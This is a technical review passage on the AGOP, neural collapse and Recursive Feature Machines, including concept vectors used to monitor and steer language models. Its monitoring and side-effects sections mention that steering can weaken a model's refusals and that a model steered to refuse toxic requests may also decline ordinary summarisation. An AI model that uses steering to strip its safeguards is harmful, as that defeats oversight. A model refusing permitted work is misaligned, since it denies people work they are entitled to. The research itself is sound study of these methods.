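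This calculation does not use the images. The model would predict the same collapse if the labels were shuffled among the images, so it cannot explain what the data contribute. Hong and Ling, whom *CÆNL* also cites, show that in shallow ReLU networks the conditions for collapse depend on the strength of the signal in the data, and that collapse can coexist with poor generalisation when the signal is weak.

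Several papers also go beyond free features. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) concerns data in which inputs have positive inner products only with others of their own class. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) uses the mean-field regime, which describes very wide networks that still learn features. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the question to modern architectures. The AGOP is another way to account for the data, which models with free features leave out.

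### Collapse in Deep RFM

Beaglehole, Súkeník, Mondelli and Belkin study collapse in Deep RFM, a layered version of the recursive feature machine, in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*. Each layer takes the current feature vectors of the training examples and transforms them in five steps:

1. Scale every vector to length 1.
2. Fit a kernel machine that predicts the labels from these vectors.
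3. Compute the machine's AGOP, M.
4. Multiply every vector by M^(1/2).
5. Multiply the result by a matrix R of random, untrained weights and apply a nonlinearity, either ReLU or cosine.

After the last layer, a kernel machine makes the predictions. The procedure does not use backpropagation. It computes only one AGOP per layer, whereas an ordinary RFM repeats the fit.

Steps 4 and 5 together act like a network layer with weights RM^(1/2). The NFM of this layer is M^(1/2)RᵀRM^(1/2), and its average over the random weights is proportional to M. Deep RFM therefore has a version of the ansatz with exponent 1 built in, although M comes from the layer's own kernel machine and not from the complete network.

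Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues ran Deep RFM on 50,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. After 18 layers, the features were close to full collapse on all three datasets. When the feature vectors were centred and scaled to length 1, pairs from the same class had inner products near 1 and pairs from different classes had inner products near −1/9, as the symmetric arrangement requires for ten classes.

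Measurements before and after each step show that the variability ratio improved only at the multiplication by M^(1/2), and that the random layer made it slightly worse. These measurements compare steps within the same model, not complete models with and without the AGOP.

There is a good reason to expect random layers alone to fail. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, a wide random ReLU layer produces features with inner product

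(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

The map takes an inner product of 0.9 to 0.91 and one of 0 to 0.32. If these are the values within and between classes, the variability ratio rises by about 38%. Distances shrink both within and between classes, and the ratio rises because those between classes shrink by a larger proportion. The formula therefore contradicts the claim by Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues that the map generally increases distances.

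### Two theorems about Deep RFM

The four points from before illustrate the idea behind the first theorem. The linear function f(x) = x₁ fits their labels, 1 and −1, exactly, and its AGOP is diag(1, 0). Multiplying the points by the square root of this matrix moves each one to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so a single step produces full collapse.

The same happens with any linear predictor f(x) = Bx that fits one-hot labels exactly. Its AGOP is BᵀB, so two mapped inputs x and z have inner product

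xᵀBᵀBz = f(x) · f(z),

which is 1 if their labels agree and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the overall mean turns these perpendicular class means into the symmetric arrangement.

The theorem covers kernels that are close to linear, under these conditions:

- The matrix of kernel values is the matrix of ordinary inner products plus a small constant, λ₁, on the diagonal. Such approximations are common for high-dimensional data.
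- The random layer likewise adds a constant, λ₂, to the diagonal of the inner products.
- The fit uses no ridge, and a fixed rescaling replaces the normalisation in step 1.
- The inputs have at least as many coordinates as there are examples, and their matrix of inner products is invertible.
- λ₁ is much smaller than λ₂, by a margin that grows with the number of examples.

From the second layer on, the gap between the features' inner products and those of the labels shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, until it is of order (λ₁/λ₂)².

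These conditions differ from the experiments in important ways. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues note that a requirement on a later layer can replace the one on the inputs, but that layer then needs more features than examples. They used only 1,024 or 4,096 random features for 50,000 images, so the matrix of inner products could not be invertible. The proof also requires the first layer to bring the features very close to collapse, while in the experiments the collapse developed over many layers.

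The second theorem concerns the best kernel for the training set. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty of ν times the squared norm of the predictor. Suppose one can also choose the matrix of similarities between training examples, as long as it is positive semidefinite, with no negative entries and ones on the diagonal. The unique best choice gives similarity 1 to every pair from the same class and 0 to every other pair.

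Ridge regression fits a fraction κ/(κ + ν) of the part of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ. The eigenvalues add up to the number of examples, and in the collapsed matrix this total is entirely in directions needed to represent the labels. With 100 examples per class and ν = 1, ridge regression fits 99% of the labels using the collapsed matrix, compared with 50% using a matrix that has zero similarity between different examples.

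An RFM can adjust similarities only by re-weighting its inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, re-weighting can approach the best matrix, but only as the distance between classes goes to infinity. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues argue informally, but do not prove, that RFMs tend to minimise this objective.

Both theorems also hold for random labels, since neither requires the labels to follow a rule. Unlike in the unconstrained features model, the data enter through the AGOP, but the final pattern still matches the training labels. The theorems therefore explain how features can collapse, but they do not distinguish networks that generalise from those that have memorised.

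### The source of collapse in trained networks

To test whether ordinary networks collapse in a similar way, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues split each layer into two parts. With the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ, the layer first applies SVᵀ, which selects input directions and scales them, and then U and the nonlinearity φ. U only rotates the result, so it does not affect the variability ratio. The ratio after multiplication by W is

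tr(WᵀW Σ_W) / tr(WᵀW Σ_B),

where Σ_W and Σ_B describe the layer's input. The NFM therefore fully determines the linear part's effect on the ratio, and any further change must come from φ.

They trained fully connected networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using SGD, squared error and small initial weights. For the two convolutional architectures, they replaced the usual classifier with five fully connected layers of 512 neurons and measured collapse only in those layers. In all nine combinations, SVᵀ could account for most of the fall in the ratio, while ReLU changed the ratio little. They plot these shares but give no percentages.

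ReLU is still necessary, because the network could not fit the data without it. It plays a related role in the theory for Deep RFM, because a linear random map has λ₂ = 0, which rules out the favourable case in the first theorem.

The experiment identifies the NFM as the main cause of within-class collapse. Attributing the collapse to the AGOP also requires the ansatz, which held only moderately well in these networks. The average Pearson correlation between the NFM and the square root of the AGOP was 0.74 both for the fully connected networks on MNIST (standard deviation 0.13) and for ResNet on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.17).

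A matrix can have such a correlation with the NFM and still affect collapse very differently. In the four-point example, an NFM of diag(1, 0) lowers the ratio from 1 to 0. The matrix diag(1, 0.91) has a cosine of 0.74 with this NFM but would lower the ratio only to 0.91. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a more extreme mismatch, with a cosine near zero. A more direct test would be to multiply each layer's input by a suitable root of that layer's AGOP and measure the ratio again.

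The symmetric arrangement of class means is harder to attribute to the AGOP. Deep RFM produced it, but in the trained networks it was strong only in the last layer. Earlier studies that found it in intermediate layers used large initial weights. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards low rank when the initial weights are small. The means of ten symmetrically arranged classes span nine dimensions, so a layer of lower rank cannot produce this arrangement. *CÆNL* notes that even with free features, a model with several layers can favour solutions of lower rank over full collapse.

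### Why the ansatz implies low-rank weights

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. If the ansatz holds exactly, the first-layer weights W₁ have the same rank as the AGOP. When the output does not change with small movements of the input along a direction v at any training input, the AGOP and all its positive powers map v to zero. The NFM then also maps v to zero, so W₁v = 0. A network that depends on only r directions therefore has a first layer of rank r.

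This restriction matters because later layers can also cancel an irrelevant direction. For example, the three-neuron network from the beginning has a first layer of rank 2, but its output varies in only one direction.

The prediction fits the low-dimensional structure that Tansley and colleagues found in the first-layer weights of their ReLU networks with two to five layers. To compare networks of different depths, they divided the singular values by the largest one and plotted them beside those of the target's gradient outer product. The plot shows only the sizes of the singular values, so it does not establish that the directions with the largest singular values in W₁ are those on which the target depends.

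The networks were also trained with weight decay of 10⁻³, which can produce the same result without the ansatz. By FACT, ‖W₁v‖² at a stationary point is a sum of terms, each proportional to the loss's derivative along v at one training input. If the output's derivative along v is zero at every training input, the loss's derivative is too, so ‖W₁v‖ is zero. The NFM and the AGOP therefore have equal rank at any stationary point, whatever the relation between their non-zero eigenvalues. Supporting the ansatz specifically would require comparing the relative strengths of the remaining directions.

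### Low rank from the training procedure

Other explanations of low-rank weights do not involve the target. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that one example changes a fully connected layer by a matrix of rank one. A batch of B examples therefore adds a matrix of rank at most B. The paper's version of weight decay, with coefficient λ, also multiplies the existing weights by 1 − 2ηλ at each step of size η. After k steps, the older weights have shrunk to nearly zero, leaving a sum of k updates with rank at most kB.

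If the size of the weights settles down, W comes within a relative error ε of a matrix with rank at most

B log(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

This bound does not depend on the data or the layer's width, but it can be far too large to be useful. With batches of 128, a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it is about 6.8 million for an error of 1%. Its qualitative predictions held in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank. The effect on generalisation was marginal, so a lower rank does not by itself mean that a network has selected better features.

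In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) reach a similar conclusion for stationary points. They measure how close a matrix is to rank one by dividing the square root of the sum of its squared singular values by its largest singular value. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and √k for a matrix whose k nonzero singular values are equal. In their experiments, stronger weight decay brought the layers closer to rank one on average, even in shallow networks that misclassified many examples, so low rank does not require an accurate fit.

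Neural collapse can also lower the rank of the weights. At a stationary point with weight decay, each row of W is a weighted sum of the layer's input vectors. If those inputs have collapsed to C class means, W has rank at most C. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori use a similar idea to interpret an earlier result on deep ReLU networks, in which extra layers stay close to low rank because their inputs are already close to low rank.

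However, weights can become low-rank without weight decay. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori cite proofs that gradient flow without it drives the hidden weights of shallow ReLU networks to rank one or two on certain well-separated data. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) describes a result that low-rank data confine the weight updates of deep linear networks to a small subspace throughout training. A 2026 survey, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, notes that the known links between weight decay and low-rank weights come from idealised settings.

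## Finding and using concept directions in language models

An RFM can also help to read and influence an already trained network. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adsera and Mikhail Belkin use RFMs to find concept vectors, which are directions in a language model's internal activations that correspond to concepts such as a mood, a topic or a programming language. They released a preprint in 2025 and published the work in *Science* on 19 February 2026, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). Concept vectors can be used for monitoring, which means measuring how strongly a concept is present in the activations, and for steering, which means adding the vector to the activations to change what the model writes.

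### From labelled prompts to a direction

A language model passes its tokens through a series of transformer blocks. Each block produces one activation vector per token, with 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The method has five steps:

1. Collect prompts and label each one 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it does not.
2. Run the prompts through the model and record one activation vector h per prompt at every block, usually from a token near the end.
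3. At each block, fit an RFM g that predicts the label from h.
4. Compute the AGOP of g over the recorded activations and take the eigenvector v with the largest eigenvalue.
5. Choose the sign of v. Both v and −v are eigenvectors, so one takes the version for which h · v tends to rise with the label.

To steer the model, one adds a multiple εv of the concept vector v to the activation h at the chosen blocks while the model generates text. A positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. To monitor the model, one projects new activations onto the concept vectors and fits a second predictor to the resulting values from all blocks. According to UC San Diego, finding the vectors takes less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and requires fewer than 500 examples.

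The AGOP in step 4 is that of g, a probe (a small predictor fitted to another model's activations), not that of the language model. To test the ansatz, one would differentiate the language model's own output with respect to h and compare the resulting AGOP with the weights that act on h. The two AGOPs can differ completely. Suppose one coordinate of h indicates which language a text is in, but no later block uses it. The probe's AGOP could point along this coordinate, while the language model's AGOP would be zero there. Successful steering along v shows that the output responds to v, but it doesn't show whether the NFM and the AGOP are proportional.

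The simpler methods also produce one vector per block. Difference of means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. Principal component analysis takes the direction in which the differences between activations vary most. Linear and logistic regression use the weights w of a linear probe. Since the AGOP of a linear function contains only the direction of its weights, any advantage of an RFM over linear regression must come from the nonlinear kernel.

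### Monitoring harmful, toxic and untruthful text

The preprint tested monitoring on three benchmarks: AgentHarm, with harmful tasks for AI agents; ToxicChat, with toxic messages to chatbots; and TruthGen, with truthful and untruthful statements. The table gives F1 scores for activations from Llama-3.3-70B. F1 is high only if a method flags most of the relevant items and few others.

| Method | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
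|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, all blocks combined | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
| Linear regression, all blocks combined | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Logistic regression, all blocks combined | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.907 |
| RFM, best single block | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
| Linear regression, best single block | 0.669 | 0.734 | 0.907 |
| Asking Llama-3.3-70B directly | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

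The RFM's lead was large only on AgentHarm with a single block. When the method combined all blocks, linear regression did about as well as the RFM on all three benchmarks. Across three language models, it scored higher than the RFM in seven of the nine pairs of model and benchmark. Combining blocks helped most with toxicity, where it raised the RFM's score from 0.566 to 0.722 on Llama-3.1-8B.

Probes did much better than directly questioned judges on the first two benchmarks, but the comparison is uneven because the probes learned from labelled examples and the judges were only given a question. GPT-4o's score of 0.127 on AgentHarm is also suspiciously low. If half of the items are harmful, flagging every item would score 0.67, so the wording of the question may account for part of the gap. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on TruthGen because earlier GPT models wrote many of the statements.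 ToxicChat-T5-Large, a model built for the toxicity benchmark, scored 0.772, slightly better than any of the probes.

The combined method detected hallucinations in the FAVA dataset better than LLM-Check, a specialised detector that the preprint describes as the previous best. As with toxicity, the main benefit is that one general method comes close to or outperforms specialised tools.

### Steering text and code

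Beaglehole and colleagues tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. In one test, they asked the models to rewrite Python programs, without mentioning another language, and added the vector for JavaScript. They tried several coefficients for each method and kept the best. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. RFM vectors scored highest, followed by both kinds of regression and then difference of means. Principal components produced no valid translations. They also ran 15 of the top-rated programs. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other did so after they removed a stray brace.

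The choice of method mattered much less for human languages. All the methods could make the models answer in Chinese, German or Spanish, with similar average ratings.

Another comparison used questions about Cam Newton, an American football player, and Isaac Newton. When steered with principal components, Llama described the football player as a basketball champion, and with linear regression it credited him with inventing baseball. With the RFM, its answers about him were accurate, but when steered in the other direction it called the physicist "Cam Newton" and gave the wrong birth year. These are single examples, so they only illustrate the differences between the methods.

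The labels in step 1 can also be numbers on a scale. Beaglehole and colleagues fitted an RFM to the star ratings of Amazon reviews and used the resulting vector to steer reviews of 100 "average" items. Changing the coefficient moved the ratings gradually between low and high. Linear regression can also use such labels, but difference of means cannot use them directly because it needs two groups.

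The *Science* study covered 512 concepts. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reused this benchmark in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* and found that the earlier procedure successfully steered fewer than half of the concepts on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Which token to record

The low success rate depended largely on step 2. For each concept, the benchmark prompts the model for its opinion of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". Half of the prompts begin with an instruction that activates the concept, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. The original study recorded the activation at the marker that closes the header.

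Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the prompts and the RFM the same and changed only the token. The table shows the percentage of concepts they could steer. Topophiles are people who love a particular place.

| Recorded token | Moods | Experts | Personas | Topophiles | Fears | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 72.5 | 36.3 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 78.8 | 13.5 | 24.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 26.6 |
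| Closing marker | 99.0 | 54.7 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 49.3 |
| Newline | 96.9 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 39.9 |
| Guided choice | 99.0 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 | 72.7 | 78.2 |

No single token works best for every class. Four tokens and 32 blocks give 4³² possible combinations, which is far too many to test. The guided method instead picks the token with the highest attention to the added instruction at each block. Most of its gain comes from finding the right token for each class. Choosing the best fixed token for each class in advance would give an average of 73.5%. The rest of the gain comes almost entirely from the expert personas, where varying the token between blocks works much better than using any fixed token.

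Two further changes raised the success rate to about 95%. First, the labels reflect the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, instead of being 0 or 1, because the same instruction can affect some prompts more than others. Second, the method steers only blocks where this attention is significantly higher than chance.

Guided token choice gave similar improvements with difference of means, principal components and both kinds of regression. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a linear direction for a concept. Differences between RFMs and simpler methods are also hard to interpret if the token suits one method better than the others.

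### How strongly to steer

Steering normally uses the same coefficient for every input, which can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the coefficient depend on the activation:

h becomes h + (c · h + b)v.

The concept vector v comes from a probe, as before. Each block gets a new vector c and number b, which are trained so that the model assigns a high probability to example answers. The language model's weights stay fixed. With c = 0, this is ordinary steering with a separate strength for each block.

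The tests covered 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation, coding in C++ and changing the tone of film reviews. The prompts contained no instructions, so the steering had to make the model do the task. Up to 200 labelled prompts per task determined v, and ten example answers determined the strength. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 11 tasks and four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

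| Source of the direction | Fixed strength | Input-dependent strength |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| Difference of means | 66.6% | 76.4% |
| Random | 28.8% | 61.9% |

RFM vectors did no better than the simpler ones when the strength was fixed, and about three percentage points better when it depended on the input. Switching from fixed to input-dependent strength made a larger difference, adding 8 to 13 points for every kind of probe. Each task had only 50 test prompts, so the average for a single model can be off by about two points by chance, which makes the RFM vectors' small lead plausible but uncertain.

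The gains were largest for tasks where the right change depends on the input. With RFM vectors, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% in step-by-step arithmetic and from 43% to 65% in translation. For film reviews it rose only from 86% to 87.5%, and for writing in an overblown style it fell from 82% to 77%. A fixed strength is evidently enough for a general change of tone. Input-dependent strength can also vary the tone within one answer. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, the model made one field of a structured text more positive and another more negative while keeping the required format.

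Successful steering is weak evidence that a direction represents a concept if the steering strength depends on the input. Random vectors rarely worked with a fixed strength, so the direction clearly mattered in that case. But they reached 62% with an input-dependent strength and were competitive with RFM vectors on six of the 11 tasks. This is possible because adding (c · h)v to h is the same as multiplying h by I + vcᵀ, a small change to the network's weights that can be trained for the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, c and b contain about 131,000 trainable numbers over 32 blocks. Training can put much of the information about the task into these numbers, even if v has no connection to the concept.

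The method is therefore close to fine-tuning, which adapts a model by training some of its weights or added parameters on examples. Hsu and colleagues compared it with LoRA and ReFT, two kinds of fine-tuning that train few parameters, each limited to a rank-one change per block. On ten of the tasks, steering with RFM vectors and input-dependent strength was the most accurate for the three larger models, but only slightly ahead of LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B (83.5% against 82.9%). On the smallest model it reached 58.3%, below LoRA (62.4%) and ReFT (65.1%).

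Unlike the RFM, fine-tuning does not produce a direction that is also useful for monitoring. When Hsu and colleagues used each method's directions to detect the 11 concepts, the RFM's were 93% to 97% accurate on average over all blocks, while LoRA's and ReFT's were 68% to 74% accurate, not much better than random directions. At the best block, however, even random directions reached 85% to 96%, because if two groups of prompts differ strongly, almost any projection of their activations will differ too. These concepts are thus fairly easy to detect, and directions from logistic regression or difference of means, which the comparison did not include, might do as well as the RFM's.

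### Detecting a concept without controlling it

Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that a vector found by classification can steer a model at all, because the direction that best separates two groups need not be the one that moves members of one group to the other. Suppose that activations with and without a concept differ on average by (3, 1), and that within each group the two coordinates vary independently, with variances 9 and 0.01. Moving from one group to the other requires adding (3, 1). The best linear classifier divides the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance, which gives the direction (0.33, 100). It relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because that coordinate varies so little within each group. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.32. Adding the classifier's direction to an activation without the concept would make the classifier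 label it as having the concept, but would leave the first coordinate nearly unchanged.

Experiments with music show how wide this gap can be. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) applied the method to MusicGen-large, which generates music from text descriptions. They describe RFMs as analysing the model's internal gradients, but here too the gradients are the probe's. They fitted the probes on synthetic clips with known musical attributes. Averaging the activations over each clip, instead of using the last token, raised the probes' average score from 0.776 to 0.942.

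The first two results columns in the table give probe accuracy on the synthetic clips. The other columns give the share of generated clips in which an RFM probe detected the requested attribute. "Prompt only" means that the text description named the attribute and the model was not steered.

| Attribute | Linear probe | RFM probe | Chance | Prompt only | Weakest steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
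| Note | 0.761 | 0.850 | 0.083 | 0.436 | 0.231 | 0.824 |
| Interval | 0.618 | 0.975 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.121 | 0.223 |
| Chord type | 0.834 | 0.984 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.271 | 0.344 |
| Scale | 0.158 | 0.956 | 0.143 | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| Time signature | 0.729 | 0.900 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.172 | 0.245 |

RFMs were clearly better than linear probes at detecting concepts, especially scales, where the linear probe was hardly better than chance. They only slightly outperformed a two-layer neural network, with an average score of 0.942 against 0.929. The RFM probe recognised scales with 96% accuracy, but steering with its vector hardly affected which scale the model played. A nonlinear probe can combine many directions to recognise a scale, whereas steering uses only the first eigenvector. The probes may also have been less accurate on generated music than on synthetic clips, which would make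 steering look less effective than it was.

Steering worked well for notes. Zhao and colleagues report that the score rose from 0.23 to 0.82, but the lower figure comes from the weakest steering, not from an unsteered model. Naming the note in the prompt scored 0.436 without steering and 0.952 with the strongest steering. Because an RFM probe assigned these scores, the researchers also measured which note had the most energy in the audio. It was the requested note in 36% of clips with the prompt alone, 66% with the strongest steering alone and 85% with both, so the improvement is not an artefact of the probe.

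Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in language models in ways that prompting cannot. The music results support a similar claim for notes and, more weakly, for intervals and time signatures, where prompts alone had little effect. For scales, a prompt worked slightly better than steering.

### Unreliable vectors and side effects

A vector that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. It also found that success depended more on the dataset than on the model.

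In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering is unreliable, using difference of means on Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Each training pair consists of one prompt that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference between their activations. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, if the differences are (1, 0) for half of the pairs and (−0.8, 0.6) for the other half, the average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each and so represents neither well. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for prompts with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector.

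Braun concludes that steering vectors fail when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. An RFM may find a better direction, but it does not remove this limit, because steering still adds a multiple of one vector to every activation, even when the multiple depends on the input. Braun's experiments did not include RFM vectors, so it is unknown whether the same two measures predict when those will fail.

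Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors with different directions but similar effects. Together with the results for random vectors, this suggests that a concept has no single correct steering vector, and that a vector that works is not necessarily the model's own representation of the concept.

Steering can also harm abilities it is not meant to change. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and tested them on all 11 tasks. The damage depended strongly on the chosen task. General instruction-following hardly declined, but performance on narrower tasks sometimes fell much more, so a broad benchmark alone can miss the problem. Input-dependent steering avoided the severe losses that occurred with LoRA and ReFT. Some losses are intended, since a model steered to refuse toxic requests may also decline to summarise explicit material. Steering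 can also weaken a model's refusals, as UC San Diego acknowledges.

In Zhao and colleagues' music experiments, stronger steering made the music match its text description less well. The CLAP score, which measures this match, was 0.332 without steering. The strongest steering lowered it only to 0.303 for notes, but to 0.264 for time signatures. Steering two attributes at once lowered it to about 0.21 at moderate strength and to between 0.13 and 0.17 at high strength. Beaglehole and colleagues had combined concepts in language models by adding their vectors, for instance to get a false answer in verse, but they only gave examples and did not measure any loss of quality. When Zhao and colleagues steered one attribute with tuned settings, 12 listeners preferred the steered music. They gave it average scores of 70 to 73 for quality and adherence to the requested attribute, compared with 55 to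 60 for unsteered music.

It is unclear whether steering becomes easier as models grow. The *Science* study found that newer and larger models were more steerable, but could not test closed commercial models. In the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, RFM vectors with a fixed strength were 51% accurate on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 74% accurate on those with 8 billion and 70 billion. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reported the opposite trend in an informal test. The goal was to make models answer "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is, but the larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test used one factual question and five simple coding problems, and its vectors came from contrasting pairs, not an RFM. The two findings can both be true, because making a model adopt a mood or a persona does not require it to contradict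 something it knows.

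## Cause of feature learning or description of its result

RFMs show that the AGOP is useful for learning features from tables, modular arithmetic and the activations of language models, but they don't establish whether neural networks themselves learn through it. For the AGOP to be a mechanism of feature learning and not just a summary of its result, training would have to act through it, changing it would have to change the features, and no other quantity should work equally well in its place.

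Taken literally, the first condition fails. Let gₚ again be the output's gradient with respect to the values that a layer computes before applying φ. For squared error, a gradient step changes the layer's weights by a sum of terms rₚgₚx⁽ᵖ⁾ᵀ, where rₚ is the remaining error and x⁽ᵖ⁾ is the layer's input. The AGOP uses the gradient with respect to x⁽ᵖ⁾, which does not appear in this sum. Backpropagation calculates such a gradient only to pass it to earlier layers, so it does not need one at the first layer. If gradient descent re-weights features by the AGOP, it does so indirectly.

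### Rescaling a neuron

The ReLU network from the earlier counterexample computes max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) with two neurons. Suppose we double the first neuron's incoming weights and halve its output weight. ReLU turns a doubled input into a doubled output, so the function stays the same at every input. The AGOP depends only on the function and the data, so it stays the same too, with 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. But the NFM changes:

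| First neuron's incoming weights | Its output weight | NFM | Cosine with the AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | diag(1, 1) | 0.89 |
| (2, 0) | 1/2 | diag(4, 1) | 0.77 |
| (10, 0) | 1/10 | diag(100, 1) | 0.64 |

The AGOP can also change while the NFM stays the same. Changing the second neuron's output weight from 1 to −1 makes the off-diagonal entries of the AGOP negative but leaves the NFM at diag(1, 1). Neither matrix determines the other, so any link between them must come from how training sets the scales of the weights.

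Weight decay is one such influence. The first neuron's squared weights add up to 2 in the first row and 4.25 in the second, so weight decay favours the network in the first row. Without weight decay, gradient flow preserves the difference between a neuron's squared incoming and outgoing weights. That difference is 0 in the first row and 3.75 in the second, and further training would not change either value.

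Balance between the layers also explains the exponent 1/2 in simple cases. Let a neuron's strength s be the length of its incoming weight vector times the size of its output weight. If these two factors are equal, the neuron contributes the squared length of its incoming weights, which is s, to the NFM. Its slope is also s, but the AGOP squares slopes, so the neuron's own contribution there grows like s². Two balanced neurons with strengths 4 and 1 give an NFM of diag(4, 1) and an AGOP with 8 and 1/2 on the diagonal. The AGOP's diagonal entries thus have a ratio of 16, the square of the NFM's ratio of 4. The exponent reflects how training spreads a function over two layers and does not explain how training arrived at the function's relevant directions.

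The mismatch can also persist throughout training without affecting what the network learns. If the rescaled network in the second row of the table is trained without weight decay, with a step size four times as large for the first neuron's incoming weights and a quarter as large for its output weight, it computes the same function as the original after every gradient step, on any data. The two AGOPs therefore remain equal, but the first neuron always counts four times as much in the rescaled network's NFM. For a given exponent, the two networks cannot both satisfy the ansatz unless their neurons point the same way. With equal step sizes for all weights, the rescaled neuron would turn only a quarter as fast, so the first layer's AGOP does not determine how quickly features change either.

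In numerical experiments, Nyström rescaled adjacent layers in a way that left the initial function unchanged but altered the sizes of the separate terms in the mismatch between K and WWᵀ.

This argument shows that the two matrices need not be related and that a network can learn a task without satisfying the ansatz. Ordinary training, with its usual step sizes and initial weights, may still behave as if it followed the AGOP, and testing this requires changing the training.

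### Speed Limited Optimization

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala designed Speed Limited Optimization to make the ansatz hold more closely. The method fixes how far each layer moves per step. If Gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to Wₗ, the update is

Wₗ → Wₗ − η Cₗ Gₗ / ‖Gₗ‖.

Ordinary gradient descent takes small steps where the loss is flat. With this method, each layer's step has length ηCₗ regardless of the loss, where Cₗ is a speed the experimenter chooses for that layer. In the experiments, a small constant was added to ‖Gₗ‖ so that the steps would shrink near a minimum. A layer with a high speed soon moves so far that its initial weights hardly matter, and the ordinary and centred correlations become the same.

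They first tried this on the task with five coordinates in a ring, using 256 examples with 32 inputs each and a ReLU network with two hidden layers. The speed was 500 for the first layer and 0.002 for the others. Both correlations ended close to 1 at every scale of initial weights, from 0.001 to 1. Even with large initial weights, the NFM and the AGOP both resembled the target's EGOP, and the quality of the features no longer depended on the initial scale.

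The rule also raised the correlation and improved the features on 4,000 photographs of house numbers, although the first layer's speed was only about six times that of the slower layers. In a third experiment, with three coordinates in the ring, the rule gave the highest speed at each step to the layer with the lowest correlation. All layers finished with the same high correlation, above what any layer reached with ordinary training, and the test loss was lower.

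These results show that the correlation and the quality of the features can rise together, but they do not show whether one causes the other. The intervention acts on the weights and makes the first layer move much further. That movement alone could improve both the correlation and the features. As the initial weights become a smaller share of the layer's weights, the NFM loses the part that resembles the identity matrix, which raises the correlation and makes the relevant coordinates stand out. The change in the AGOP is more informative, because the network's output has become less sensitive to irrelevant coordinates. But a first layer that has learned the task would have this effect whether or not the AGOP guided the learning.

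Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala themselves suggest another explanation for why the ansatz holds. The later layers hardly change under this rule, so K may change slowly or in only one direction, which would give the first layer's weights W time to align with it.

In a network, no intervention can change only the first layer's AGOP, though that would be a cleaner test. This AGOP depends only on the function and the data, so changing it means changing the predictions. The penalty on the AGOP's trace that caused grokking in the earlier experiments has the same problem.

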